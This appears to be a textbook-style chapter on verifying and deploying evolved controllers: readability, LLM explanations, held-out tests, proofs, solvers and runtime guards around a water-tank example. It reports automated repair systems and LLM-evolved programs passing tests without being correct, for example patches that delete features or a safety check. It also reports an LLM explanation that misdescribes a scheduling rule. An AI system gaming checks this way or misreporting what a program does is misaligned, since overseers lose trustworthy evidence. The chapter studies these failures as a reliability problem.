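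A reader can simplify the rule further by using facts about the factory. The scheduling rule also contains min(NPT/NPT, min(NIQ, PT)), where PT is an operation's processing time. Once NPT/NPT is replaced by 1, this is the smallest of 1, NIQ and PT. In the simulated factory no operation takes less than about 6.7 time units, and NIQ is a whole number, so the expression is 0 when the queue is empty and 1 otherwise. This would stop being true if the factory introduced an operation shorter than one time unit, and the reviewer should write down a condition like this next to the simplified program.

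### What remains of evolved trees

In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Banzhaf and Bakurov automated the search for redundant code and measured how much of a typical tree remains without it. They evolved formulas for five real prediction problems, such as the strength of concrete, over 100 generations of 100 programs each, with no limit on program size. They used the biological terms genotype for the full tree and phenotype for the part that determines its behaviour.

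One tool records the output of every subtree on every training case and looks for pairs of subtrees whose outputs match. It finds the largest subtree that has a match, replaces it with the smallest subtree that matches it, and repeats this until no pairs remain. It can find redundancy across different branches. For example, if one branch contains 3 × x and another contains x + x + x, it uses the shorter version in both.

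When the tool merged only subtrees whose outputs matched to five decimal places, the trees shrank to between a half and a third of their original size on average. Banzhaf and Bakurov also let it merge subtrees whose outputs were only close. This made the trees 10 to 20 times smaller than the originals, but the best programs got worse. The rougher settings reduced one program, which predicted how far wet concrete slumps, to a single node that was easy to read but of little use. However, rough simplification improved the average program in the population, perhaps because poor programs contain a lot of harmful code.

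The first kind of simplification, which Banzhaf and Bakurov call exact, is exact only on the training cases. Suppose again that every test of the tank used an inflow of 0 or 1. Then q × q would always equal q in the tests, and the tool would reduce (0.8 × q × q) + (h − 1.5) to the safe controller. At half inflow, the original lets the level settle at 1.72 m, while the reduced version holds it at 1.52 m. The reduced version happens to be better, but if the original kept running the valve, a reviewer who approved the reduced version would have approved a program that was not in use.

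Simplifying an evolved program to make it easier to read is therefore safe only if every step preserves the program's behavior for all inputs the machine can receive, or if the simplified program is the one tested and used.

### Behaviour trees on a flapping robot

Designers can also choose a form of program that is easy to read. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) did this for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram robot with flapping wings and two tiny cameras. The robot had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The program controlled only the steering, while a person kept the robot at the right height.

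A behaviour tree consists of conditions, such as "is the wall close?", and actions, such as "turn right", joined by two kinds of node. The robot runs through the tree about ten times a second. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure, so the robot turns only if the condition before the turn is true. A selector node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. Scheper and colleagues also processed the camera images first, so that the tree received four quantities a person can picture, including how near the surroundings are and where the window appears in view.

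Selection favored the smaller of two equally good trees, and sometimes a slightly worse tree if it was smaller. The average tree size started at about 5,000 nodes, rose to 7,000 and ended below 150. The best tree had 32 nodes, and only eight remained after the researchers pruned those that had no effect. A hand-written tree for the same task had more than 20.

The eight nodes contain three behaviours. The robot normally drifts slightly to the right, turns hard right near a wall, and turns moderately left when it detects the window. A reader can see that the tree never uses the window's position in the image, so the robot can drift off line, lose sight of the window and then turn too close to the wall. Some simulated flights crashed this way.

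In 250 simulated flights, the evolved tree succeeded 88% of the time and the hand-written one 82%. At first, neither tree got the real DelFly robot through the window. Its minimum turning radius was 0.5 m, compared with 1.25 m in the simulator, and there were draughts around the window.

Scheper and colleagues first tried to correct only the final approach to the window, which didn't work because the approach depended on how the robot had avoided the walls. They then adjusted the behaviours one at a time until the real flight resembled the simulated one. They relaxed the threshold for detecting a window, which the real cameras never reached, and widened the turns. They reduced the distance at which the robot avoided walls from about 4 m to 2.5 m because the real room was smaller. Adjusting the evolved tree took about three flights of three minutes each, compared with eight flights for the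 hand-written tree, which had more nodes to adjust.

The evolved tree then succeeded in 14 of 26 real flights and the hand-written one in 12. A difference of two flights is no evidence that the evolved tree was better. The failures are more informative because they matched what the researchers had expected. The hand-written tree could turn either way at a wall, so it sometimes got stuck in corners, as it did in four real flights. The evolved tree always turned right and never got stuck. The experiment shows that people can repair an evolved tree by reading it. It did not include a neural network, so it does not show how much harder a network would have been to repair.

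### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain a program in plain English within seconds. EvoSpeak uses ChatGPT 4.0 to analyse scheduling rules from earlier runs, write a starting population based on them, and explain the winning rule after evolution. This starting population led to significantly better schedules in three of six single-objective tests, although the gains were small. In one, the average time a job spent in the factory fell from 571 to 565 units. The model's starting rules also tended to be longer than random ones, which leaves more to explain.

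There is much less evidence for the explanations. Xu and colleagues set out to judge them for clarity, fidelity and usefulness, but they don't report asking any readers to judge them or testing their fidelity. One explanation they print is wrong. It describes a rule as using slack (the spare time before a job is due) and transport times. The rule contains the transport time, processing times, queue sizes and the number of operations remaining, but neither slack nor a due date. A manager who trusted the explanation would wrongly expect the rule to hurry late jobs.

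An explanation can also be accurate and still not help. Maddigan and colleagues built a chatbot that answers questions about evolved trees, and tried it on a tree that combines measurements of Italian wines. With the inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, the tree reduces by hand to

S(max(0, proline − colour)) × (alcohol + colour + 0.5951)

where S is a rising curve that equals 0.5 at zero. Proline, an amino acid, therefore has no effect whenever its scaled value is below that of colour intensity. When the researchers asked about this tree, the chatbot correctly listed the three inputs and added general facts, such as that proline contributes to a wine's flavour. Nothing in the answer would let a reader predict an output or discover when proline stops mattering. Maddigan and colleagues checked the answers against the trees themselves, and left tests with other readers to future work. While developing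 the prompts they also saw the models invent information.

A better test of an explanation is whether somebody can predict the program's behaviour from it alone. Bashir and colleagues automated this with GPT-4. One copy of the model explains a program without going through it line by line, a second copy tries to rebuild the program from that explanation, and the researchers compare what the two programs do. They used ten ordinary C programs and ten deliberately obscure ones that did the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly rebuilt all of the ordinary programs and none of the obscure ones.

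They then tested twenty computer-generated programs that play a strategy game, adding lines that did nothing:

| Useless lines added | Actions on which the rebuilt program agreed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% |
| 23 | 73.2% |

Two different programs picked from the same set of twenty agreed on 73.3% of actions. So when the program contained 23 useless lines, its explanation was no better on this measure than a description of a different program in the set. This is a good reason to simplify a program before asking a language model to explain it.

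The method has limits. Bashir and colleagues took the best of five attempts at rebuilding each program, which makes the explanations look better. The reader was a language model, which may know more about strategy games than a human novice, and the researchers regard studies with people as the gold standard. They warn against using the score as a goal for the search, because the explanations could then become disguised code.

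The comparison also has to cover situations where an omission would change the output. "The valve opens in proportion to the inflow" fully explains parent B but leaves out half of the safe controller. A program rebuilt from that explanation as 0.8 × q would match the safe controller in every test at 1.5 m, where h − 1.5 is zero. Only tests at other levels would reveal that the explanation omits the part that prevents a flood.

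### Does readability cost performance?

Making a controller simple enough to understand sometimes reduces its performance, but not always. Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small controllers (linear formulas, decision trees and compact networks) to imitate large neural networks on simple control problems, simulated robots and video games. On a spacecraft-landing task, controllers could become simpler up to a point without losing any reward, and a small network offered the best balance of simplicity and reward. On the video game Pong, a decision tree offered the best balance, and the more complex controllers failed to solve the game. On Seaquest, a game that represents each situation with 180 numbers, no small controller reached the required score.

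A readable solution for Seaquest may still be possible, since the controllers in the study could only imitate an expert and had fixed maximum sizes. But the failure fits the study's general pattern, in which the number of inputs best predicted how simple a good controller could be. The tank has two inputs, so its designer has little reason to accept an unreadable program.

Readable programs can also take longer to find. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) reports that evolving readable rules took more computation and longer training than using neural networks alone. It argues that the extra computation and time may be justified when experts have to audit decisions. Google's engineers counted readability as an advantage of an evolved scheduling rule that they put into service.

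Designers do not have to fix the balance between accuracy and simplicity in advance. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. It compared the programs on both measures and studied the simplest ones that predicted well instead of the most accurate. In *Less is More* (2022), Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues draw on their experience of bringing research into clinics to argue that GP should focus on simple models from the start.

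### Do people understand short programs?

The most direct evidence comes from the 2020 study by Virgolin and colleagues, who asked 334 people about random formulas and collected 2,672 answers. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph, and the rest asked how the formula behaved as one input changed, for example whether it could become negative or undefined. The two kinds of question roughly match a reviewer's need to predict outputs and foresee failures.

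The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a simple formula to the result, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5p − 3.4n − 4.5c

Here s is the number of nodes, p is the number of operations, n is how many of those are not basic arithmetic (such as a sine), and c is the number of times one such operation is directly inside another. The safe tank controller has seven nodes and three arithmetic operations, so its predicted score is 76.2. A purely arithmetic formula with 29 nodes would get 66.3. The formula sin(cos(h)) has only three nodes but gets 66.2, so by this measure it is about as hard to understand as the 29-node formula.

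A node limit alone may therefore produce short formulas that people find hard to understand. When Virgolin and colleagues made GP optimise this score instead of size, the formulas were often longer but had fewer nested functions, and on most problems they were more accurate. The researchers judged these formulas at least as easy to read, but did not test them on new readers. Running algebra software on some of the finished formulas did not shorten them on average and raised the predicted score by only 8%, probably because formulas this small contain little redundant code.

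The formula for the score accounts for only about half the variation in the answers. The respondents came mainly from research departments and online groups, including one for mathematics, so other readers may do worse. The questions also covered formulas on their own, not controllers connected to a machine, where a reader has to work out what happens over hundreds of steps.

A team can test its own reviewers on the real task. For the tank, it could give them the program and the tank's equation, and ask them for the valve opening in ten situations and the conditions that would cause an overflow. It could also include 0.8325 × q without comment, to see whether they notice that it omits the level.

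## Testing and proving what an evolved program does

Two tank controllers can behave identically in every test and still differ in important conditions that the tests missed. For example, the program h − 1, where h is the water level in metres, ignores the inflow. It keeps the valve closed until the level reaches 1 m, then opens it in proportion to the rise until it is fully open at 2 m. A second program does the same unless the inflow exceeds 0.8, when it holds the valve at 0.6 whatever the level. If the fitness cases come from a dry year in which the inflow never exceeded 0.8, the two programs get the same score.

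Suppose the tank stands at 1.9 m when the inflow rises to its maximum of 1. The level falls under h − 1, but under the rival it rises by 0.1 × (1 − 1.2 × 0.6) = 0.028 m per step. On the fourth step it reaches 2.012 m and the tank overflows.

A reviewer might notice the odd rule about 0.8 in a program this short, but could easily miss it in a long one. The search keeps any program that passes the fitness cases, and many of those programs may be wrong everywhere else. Some of the best evidence of how often this happens comes from automatic bug repair.

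### Repairs that passed their tests

GenProg, which repairs C programs by copying or deleting lines, needs a set of tests that includes at least one the faulty program fails. It stops when it finds a patch that passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches and checked whether the patched programs gave correct outputs on the original test inputs. They called a patch plausible if every output was correct, then examined each plausible patch to see whether it really fixed the bug.

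| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the first drop came from faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch that produced the wrong image could pass. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success. Only 29 of the 196 accepted PHP patches were plausible.

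The drop from 110 to 5 has a different cause. These patches gave the right output on every test, but 104 of them amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it return early. Often the bug was in a feature that only one test used, so removing the feature made that test pass and broke no others. In one case the bug was a badly written safety check in libtiff. The patch removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's computer.

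Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test how much of GenProg's complexity these results required. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, slightly better than GenProg.

Better tests stopped GenProg from producing incorrect patches but did not help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. When they added tests to expose these as well, it produced no patches.

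They suggest two reasons. First, GenProg can build few correct patches. A richer system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only three of those. Second, the score gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so there was no score between theirs and a perfect one to reward a patch that was getting closer. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reached a similar result on 224 other bugs, where automatically generated tests changed the patches but were not effective at turning wrong ones into right ones.

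A wrong patch can still get some of a program's behaviour right, and a second study measured how much. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) covers 998 faulty student-written versions of six short programs assigned in a programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the specification and one that a tool generated from a model solution. GenProg used the instructor's tests to repair the programs, and the generated tests were held out to check the patches.

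GenProg found patches for 466 of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. The patches passed a median of 75% and an average of 68.7% of the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix something. Removing unnecessary edits from the patches did not reduce the overfitting, which fits the earlier evidence that small programs can overfit too.

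The quality of the tests did matter. Patches passed more held-out tests when the repair used a larger share of the instructor's tests. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two sets, repairing with the generated tests and checking with the instructor's, GenProg's patches did much worse. For the tank, this favours tests that somebody writes from the specification ("the level must never pass 2 m") over tests derived from an existing controller.

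The students also overfitted, and GenProg did no worse. Beginners wrote the programs, which were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the comparison is weak evidence about experienced engineers.

Researchers still consider the problem important. In June 2025 the software-testing conference ISSTA, which had published the re-examination of GenProg ten years earlier, invited Qi and colleagues to give its "most influential paper" talk. Language models can write repairs far beyond what GenProg could produce, but their programs can still pass the visible tests without being correct. When Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored LLM-evolved contest programs on private tests in 2026, as many had got worse during evolution as had improved.

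### What fresh tests can show

Held-out tests also allow a calculation of how often a controller might still fail. Suppose a controller fails in a share p of the situations it will meet. The chance that it passes n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.9%. So a controller that fails more than 1% of the time has a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. If it never fails in those trials, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the upper limit is close to 3/n. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

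A limit of 1% is not reassuring for a tank, because if each trial represents an hour of operation, a 1% failure rate means an overflow about every four days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. Running them on the real tank at a minute each would take nearly six years. A simulator could run them in a few hours, but the resulting limit would apply only to failures in the simulator.

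The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Three hundred steps of one run don't count as 300 trials, because the level at each step depends on the level before. The trials also have to come from the situations the controller will face in use. The rival can pass 3 million trials if they all come from the dry year.

Trials that guided selection can't be reused to set a meaningful limit on the failure rate. Suppose a search tries 1,000 controllers that all fail 2% of the time, and scores each on 300 trials. Each has a 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.23%, chance of passing every trial, so about two will have a perfect record by luck, and the search will return one of them. Its 300 successes appear to limit its failure rate to 1%, but the true rate is 2%. A fresh set of 300 trials would include at least one failure 99.8% of the time.

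Even choosing among finalists weakens the test evidence. If an engineer tests five finalists on fresh trials and keeps one that never fails, each finalist needs 459 trials instead of 300 to support the same claim.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are inefficient at finding rare failures. Suppose the inflow takes a new random value between 0 and 1 at every step, and the tank starts at 1.9 m. The rival then lets the tank overflow within four steps only if the four inflows average more than 0.97, which happens about once in 116,000 trials.

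An evolutionary search can find the same failure quickly. The controller now stays fixed, and the search evolves patterns of inflow. Each pattern's fitness is the water level after four steps, so selection favours the patterns that come closest to flooding the room. Raising any of the four inflows raises the level a little, so selection can reward small increases, and the patterns soon approach full inflow throughout.

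This works if the engineer knows what harm to look for. When nobody knows, novelty search can help by rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman describes how Goldsby and Cheng combined it with GP to uncover hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. People still have to decide which behaviours are unwanted. In later work from Cheng's group, Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues present Loki (*Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems*), a tool that looks for combinations of environmental conditions that affect systems which monitor and adapt themselves. They argue that no person could list all such combinations in advance. Lehman also mentions a search that found, in a single run, varied images that reliably fooled a neural network.

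A single failure found by a search is enough to prove that a controller can fail. But finding none doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the search's trials are neither random nor independent and may have missed the conditions in which the controller fails.

### A proof for the tank

A proof can cover every inflow pattern at once. For the tank, the specification is that a level that starts at or below 2 m never rises above 2 m. To prove that h − 1 meets it, it is enough to show that no single step can take the level from at or below 2 m to above it. The same argument then applies to every later step.

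**If the level is at or below 1.9 m,** it rises by at most 0.1 m in a step, even with the valve shut and the inflow at its maximum. The new level is therefore at most 2 m.

**When the level is above 1.9 m but no higher than 2 m**, the valve opening, h − 1, is more than 0.9, so the outflow is more than 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. The inflow is never more than 1, so the level falls.

The rival fails in the second case. When the inflow is above 0.8, its outflow is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is less than the inflow.

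The same argument works for the safe controller from earlier, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5). Above 1.9 m, its valve is either fully open, which gives an outflow of 1.2, or open by more than 0.8q + 0.4, which gives an outflow of more than 0.96q + 0.48. Both are greater than q for any inflow from 0 to 1.

The search still needs an ordinary score alongside the proof, because the proof does not show which of the two controllers is better. At full inflow, h − 1 holds the level at 1.83 m, much further from the target than the safe controller does.

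### Counterexamples from a solver

Proving each candidate safe by hand is impractical during a search, but software can automate much of the work. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and can often prove that none exist. For the tank, the engineer would use it to search for a level of at most 2 m and an inflow between 0 and 1 that give a new level above 2 m. For h − 1, it would report that none exist, which is what the proof above showed. For the rival, it might return a level of 1.98 m and an inflow of 1, which give a new level of 2.008 m.

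Counterexample-driven GP, which Krawiec, Błądek and Swan introduced in 2017, uses such answers to score programs. When a candidate violates the specification, the solver returns an input on which the candidate fails, and the system adds that input to the fitness cases. The rival, which had tied with h − 1, now scores worse. Later candidates are tested on the same input, and if they fail on a different one, the solver supplies that too.

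This resembles patching exploits one at a time, but the search for the next failure is systematic and can end in a proof. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) reports that Błądek and Krawiec used the method in 2019 to evolve formulas that had to be symmetrical or rise steadily with some input. They found that GP was very unlikely to produce such formulas from data alone.

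The solver's counterexample to the one-step question may start from a level that the controller would never let the tank reach, so a controller could fail the check and still be safe in use. The engineer can then look for a more detailed proof or choose another program whose safety is easier to establish.

The method does not depend on what writes the candidates, so it could also check those that a language model writes. The difficulty is translating them into arithmetic that a solver can accept. A tree of +, − and × is already in that form, but a Python program with loops and library calls may be far harder to convert.

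### Checking every state

Solvers suit continuous quantities such as a water level. If a system has a limited number of distinct states, a model checker can examine every state the system can reach and decide whether a property always holds. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) used such a checker as the fitness function.

Their main example was mutual exclusion, the problem of stopping two processes from using a shared resource, such as a printer, at the same time. Tests are bad at finding faults in these programs because the faults depend on timing. Suppose each process checks that the printer is free and then announces that it is using it. This usually works, but if both processes check before either announces, both will print. A model checker checks every possible order of events. If each process can be at any of ten points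 in its program and the two share three bits of memory, there are at most 10 × 10 × 2³ = 800 states, which a computer can examine almost instantly.

A plain yes or no would leave the search without guidance, as with hard constraints on a fitness function. Katz and Peled's checker therefore often grades each property at four levels:

1. No execution of the program satisfies it.
2. Some executions satisfy it.
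3. An execution can violate it only by avoiding, infinitely many times, a choice that would have led to success.
4. Every execution satisfies it.

They also ranked the properties, so a program got credit for letting each process eventually use the resource only if it also kept processes from using it at the same time. Otherwise, a program that never made a process wait could have scored well.

Each run began with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds, using only mutation. One run produced a program that kept the two processes apart but could leave one of them waiting forever. A mutation then added a line recording whose turn it was. At first this line did nothing useful, and the score fell slightly because of the length penalty. A later mutation made the waiting process check the record, and the program then satisfied every property. The result was close to Dekker's algorithm,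 a famous solution to the problem. A stronger length penalty might have removed the new line before it became useful.

With further building blocks, the search found two algorithms that Katz and Peled describe as arguably simpler than Peterson's, another standard solution. All of these results are for exactly two processes. No general method can check a program for every number of processes, so when a program must work for any number, Katz and Peled accept it once it has passed exhaustive checks at many fixed sizes. They regard this as strong evidence, but not a guarantee, that the program is correct. For example, a sorting program that handles every list of up to five numbers may still fail on a list of six.

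### Constraints on the shape of a formula

An engineer may not know the right formula for a controller but still know something about its shape. On the tank, for example, a higher level h should never make the valve close, so the derivative of the opening with respect to h must never be negative. This constraint rules out (0.8 × q) − (h − 1.5), the dangerous child from the section on evolving directly on hardware, before it runs on a real valve. It allows 0.8325 × q, whose derivative with respect to h is zero, unless the engineer requires the opening to increase with the level.

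Kronberger and colleagues added constraints of this kind to GP. They distinguish between optimistic and pessimistic methods of checking a constraint. Optimistic methods check it at a finite number of points and may miss a violation between them. Pessimistic methods calculate limits that hold everywhere in a range. The researchers chose a pessimistic method, interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7.

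Interval arithmetic can repeat the tank's proof, but only if the engineer splits the range as before. The new level is h + 0.1q − 0.12u. For all levels from 0 to 2 m, the valve opening u under h − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation gives an upper limit of 2 + 0.1 − 0 = 2.1 m and fails to prove that the tank is safe. It has combined the highest level with a shut valve, although the valve is fully open at that level. Splitting the range at 1.9 m removes the problem:

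| Level now | Valve opening | Upper limit on the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.9 m | 0 to 0.9 | 1.9 + 0.1 − 0 = 2.0 m |
| 1.9 to 2 m | 0.9 to 1 | 2 + 0.1 − 0.12 × 0.9 = 1.992 m |

The second limit is still slightly too high, because the level can't exceed 1.98 m, but it is low enough for the proof.

Kronberger and colleagues gave any formula that seemed to violate a constraint the worst possible score. They tested the method on 19 known formulas from engineering and physics, with and without noise in the data, and on four sets of real measurements. When the data were noisy, unmodified algorithms rarely found formulas that met all the constraints. With the constraints built in, the algorithms usually found formulas that met them, and these formulas behaved more sensibly outside the range of the data. In a problem about friction plates, many of the unconstrained formulas tended to infinity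 at low temperatures.

Standard GP took about five times as long with the constraints, and its error on new data was higher on 27 of the 42 problems. For the dynamic friction of the plates, the median error rose from 8.3% to 12.5% of the variation in the data. Kronberger and colleagues had expected the extra knowledge to improve accuracy and were not certain why it didn't. The limits from interval arithmetic may be too wide, so that the search rejects good formulas, as it would have rejected h − 1 without the split at 1.9 m.

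A polynomial method with the same constraints was more accurate than constrained GP, but its formulas could be harder for a reviewer to read. They could have more than a thousand terms, while the GP trees had at most 50 nodes.

The search can treat the size of a constraint violation as a second objective instead of rejecting every formula that violates a constraint. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) did this in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* and found that all the algorithms they tried could produce formulas that met every constraint. The final formula must still satisfy the constraints completely.

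### Controllers that come with a certificate

For more complicated machines, there may be no obvious place to split the problem. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, let the search look for the argument as well as the controller. Each candidate is a pair made up of a controller and a certificate, which is a function V that gives a number for every state of the machine. For a machine whose state changes smoothly, the certificate must meet three main conditions:

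- V is zero or negative wherever the machine may start.
- V is positive everywhere on the boundary of the safe region.
- Wherever V is zero or negative and the machine has not yet reached its goal, V falls at no less than some fixed rate.

The machine then can't cross the boundary before reaching its goal, because V would have to rise from zero or below to a positive number. It also has to reach the goal eventually, because V can't keep falling forever within a bounded region. In the tank example, the level works much like V. Under h − 1, the level falls by more than 8 mm per step whenever it is above 1.9 m, so a tank that starts at 1.95 m reaches 1.9 m within seven steps.

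Verdier and Mazo's fitness function has two parts. The first measures how badly a pair violates the conditions at a set of sample states, to guide the search. The second uses an SMT solver to check pairs that have no violations at those states. For each condition, the solver either proves that it holds everywhere or returns a region where it fails or nearly fails, and the method adds states from that region to the samples. A pair can get the maximum score of 1 only if the solver has proved its conditions.

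In one test, a controller had to bring a pendulum on a cart close to upright, updating its output every hundredth of a second. Verdier and Mazo fixed the form of the controller and certificate, so the search only tuned their numbers. All ten runs succeeded, taking three minutes on average. The controller was a formula with two coefficients. A published method that divides the machine's states into small regions had taken 400 seconds and produced a controller with 26,340 pieces, too many for anyone to review.

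Other problems were harder. On one system with three variables, the solver exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate. On another pendulum, no run found a valid pair. When the search also had to discover the form of the formulas, three of ten runs succeeded on a voltage converter and seven of ten on a standard steering problem, where successful runs took about 20 minutes on average. One run found a simple polynomial and a proof that it brings the steering system into a small region around a point, although theory rules out any continuous feedback formula that settles the system exactly at that point.

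A failed run does not prove that no safe controller exists, and the solver's limits restrict the method to fairly small models. If the equations are right, a successful run is much stronger evidence than any number of tests. The method can also allow for some error in the equations. Verdier and Mazo repeated the cart problem with an unknown disturbance of limited size, and the search found controllers that were provably safe for every such disturbance. Adding the disturbance doubled the average time from 12 to 24 seconds in the version with continuous control.

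### When the valve is too small

The tank's proof assumes that the valve, when fully open, passes 1.2 times the maximum inflow. Suppose scale in the real valve has reduced this to 0.96. The second case of the proof then fails, because at 1.9 m the valve passes only 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 times the maximum inflow. Starting from 1.5 m with maximum inflow, the level passes 2 m on the 26th step. The valve is then fully open, but the water keeps rising by 4 mm per step.

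The reasoning was correct, and a solver using the old equation would still report that h − 1 is safe, but the equation no longer describes the tank. A proof can fail, just as a simulated score can be wrong, when the model behind it doesn't match the real system. This proof also assumes that the sensor reports the current level and that the inflow never exceeds 1.

But the proof does show the engineer which quantities to measure. Let c be the real capacity of the valve. The second case works as written if 0.9c is at least 1, so any capacity above about 1.11 is enough. A finer argument goes further. Between 1.9 and 2 m, the next level at full inflow is

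h + 0.1(1 − c(h − 1))

This is a straight line in h, so we only need to check the two ends. At 1.9 m it gives 2 − 0.09c, which is below 2. At 2 m it gives 2 + 0.1(1 − c), which is at most 2 if c is at least 1. The program h − 1 is therefore safe for any capacity of 1 or more. If the capacity is below 1, no program can keep the tank from overflowing under sustained full inflow, and the engineer has to clean the valve or fit a larger one.

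## Releasing an evolved controller and watching it in service

The program h − 1 is provably safe as long as the fully open valve can pass at least the maximum inflow. This condition may hold on the day of the proof, but scale builds up in pipes and sensors drift. Engineers therefore put a new controller into service gradually, back it up with simple mechanisms that can override it, and keep checking that the tank still follows its equation.

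### Release in stages

The engineers first freeze the program by switching off evolution and storing the exact file that passed the tests, together with its constants, compiler settings and test results. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of risks in systems that improve themselves, recommends linking every accepted version to its origin, the evidence for it, whoever verified it and everything that depends on it. If a tank overflows two years later, this record will show which other tanks run a related program. The paper also recommends that whoever proposes a version should not be able to approve it.

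The engineers next run the new program beside the existing controller, which is called shadow execution. The new program receives the live sensor readings and calculates a valve opening, which a computer records but does not use. This can't flood anything, but it can hide a serious fault, because the old controller keeps the water at a safe level. Suppose the safe controller, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), runs the tank while parent B, 0.8 × q, runs in shadow. At full inflow, the safe controller holds the level at 1.53 m with the valve 83% open, and parent B's output is 80%. Parent B would flood the room in 117 steps if it ran the tank, even though the two outputs differ by a steady three percentage points. The engineers should therefore use the tank's equation to simulate the new program on the recorded inflows, and plot the resulting level.

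In the third stage, the new program may move the valve, but only within a band around the old controller's setting. If the band is 0.1 either way, the worst possible program can raise the settled level at full inflow from 1.53 m to 1.63 m. The largest possible rise in metres equals the movement allowed either way, so a band of 0.47 would allow an overflow. The engineers can start with 0.05 and widen the band as the records accumulate.

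In full service, the engineers remove the band but keep the old controller loaded so that they can roll back quickly. They should write down beforehand what will trigger a rollback, because people find reasons to wait once a system is proving useful. Gong and colleagues point out that restoring the software does not restore the physical system. In a power grid, for example, reverting an unsafe controller cannot stop a cascade of failures that has already begun. If the engineers switch back to the safe controller when the tank is at 1.95 m with full inflow, the level takes 13 steps to fall to 1.7 m. By 2.05 m, the tank has already overflowed.

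Each stage also has to last long enough to include difficult conditions. The rival program that holds the valve at 0.6 whenever the inflow exceeds 0.8 would pass every stage in a dry summer.

### Guards that override the controller

The tank's first runtime guard opens the valve fully whenever the level is above 1.8 m, which keeps the level from passing 1.9 m. The grammar described earlier built the same rule into every program. The guard applies it from outside the program, where no mutation or simplifier can remove it, so the limit holds whatever the controller does.

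It holds even for parent B. At full inflow, the level climbs 4 mm per step until it reaches 1.804 m. The guard then opens the valve for one step, the level falls to 1.784 m, and the climb starts again. There is no overflow, but only because the guard takes over on one step in six. Parent B would therefore look like a good controller if the engineers counted only overflows. They should also log every activation of the guard and treat repeated ones as a reason to roll back.

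This guard would also jerk the valve every six steps. If it instead keeps the valve open until the level falls below 1.7 m, it acts for six steps at a time, once every 36 steps, which causes much less wear.

The guard works only if the valve's capacity exceeds the inflow. The scale-clogged valve from the previous section has a capacity of 0.96, and even when it is fully open, full inflow raises the level from 1.9 m to 2 m in 25 steps. The guard then only slows the rise, and a second guard must cut the inflow. Nothing controls the inflow yet, so the second guard needs new hardware, such as a shut-off valve on the inlet pipe that closes when the level passes 1.9 m.

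Twenty-five steps are plenty for a slow inlet valve, but the outlet valve might also jam shut, and then the level rises by up to 0.1 m per step. If the second guard triggers above a level T and the inlet takes d further steps to close, the water can reach

T + 0.1 + 0.1d

For an inlet valve that needs two steps, T can't be higher than 1.7 m. That is below the first guard's threshold, so the second guard would often cut the inflow when opening the outlet would have been enough. If stopping the inflow is expensive, a faster inlet valve is a better solution than a lower threshold.

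A slow sensor is an even bigger problem. With the six-step delay from the simulation example, the level can rise another 0.6 m before the first guard detects that it has passed the threshold. To keep the level within 2 m, the guard would have to trigger at 1.3 m, which is below the level the controller is supposed to maintain. The guard therefore needs a faster sensor than the controller does.

Two guards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails once in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of each guard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a single blocked sensor, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000. A float that closes the inlet mechanically shares no sensor, software or power supply with the first guard.

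A guard that has failed looks the same as one that has not been triggered, so engineers have to test it. If a guard fails about once in ten years and they test it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the guard is not working about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

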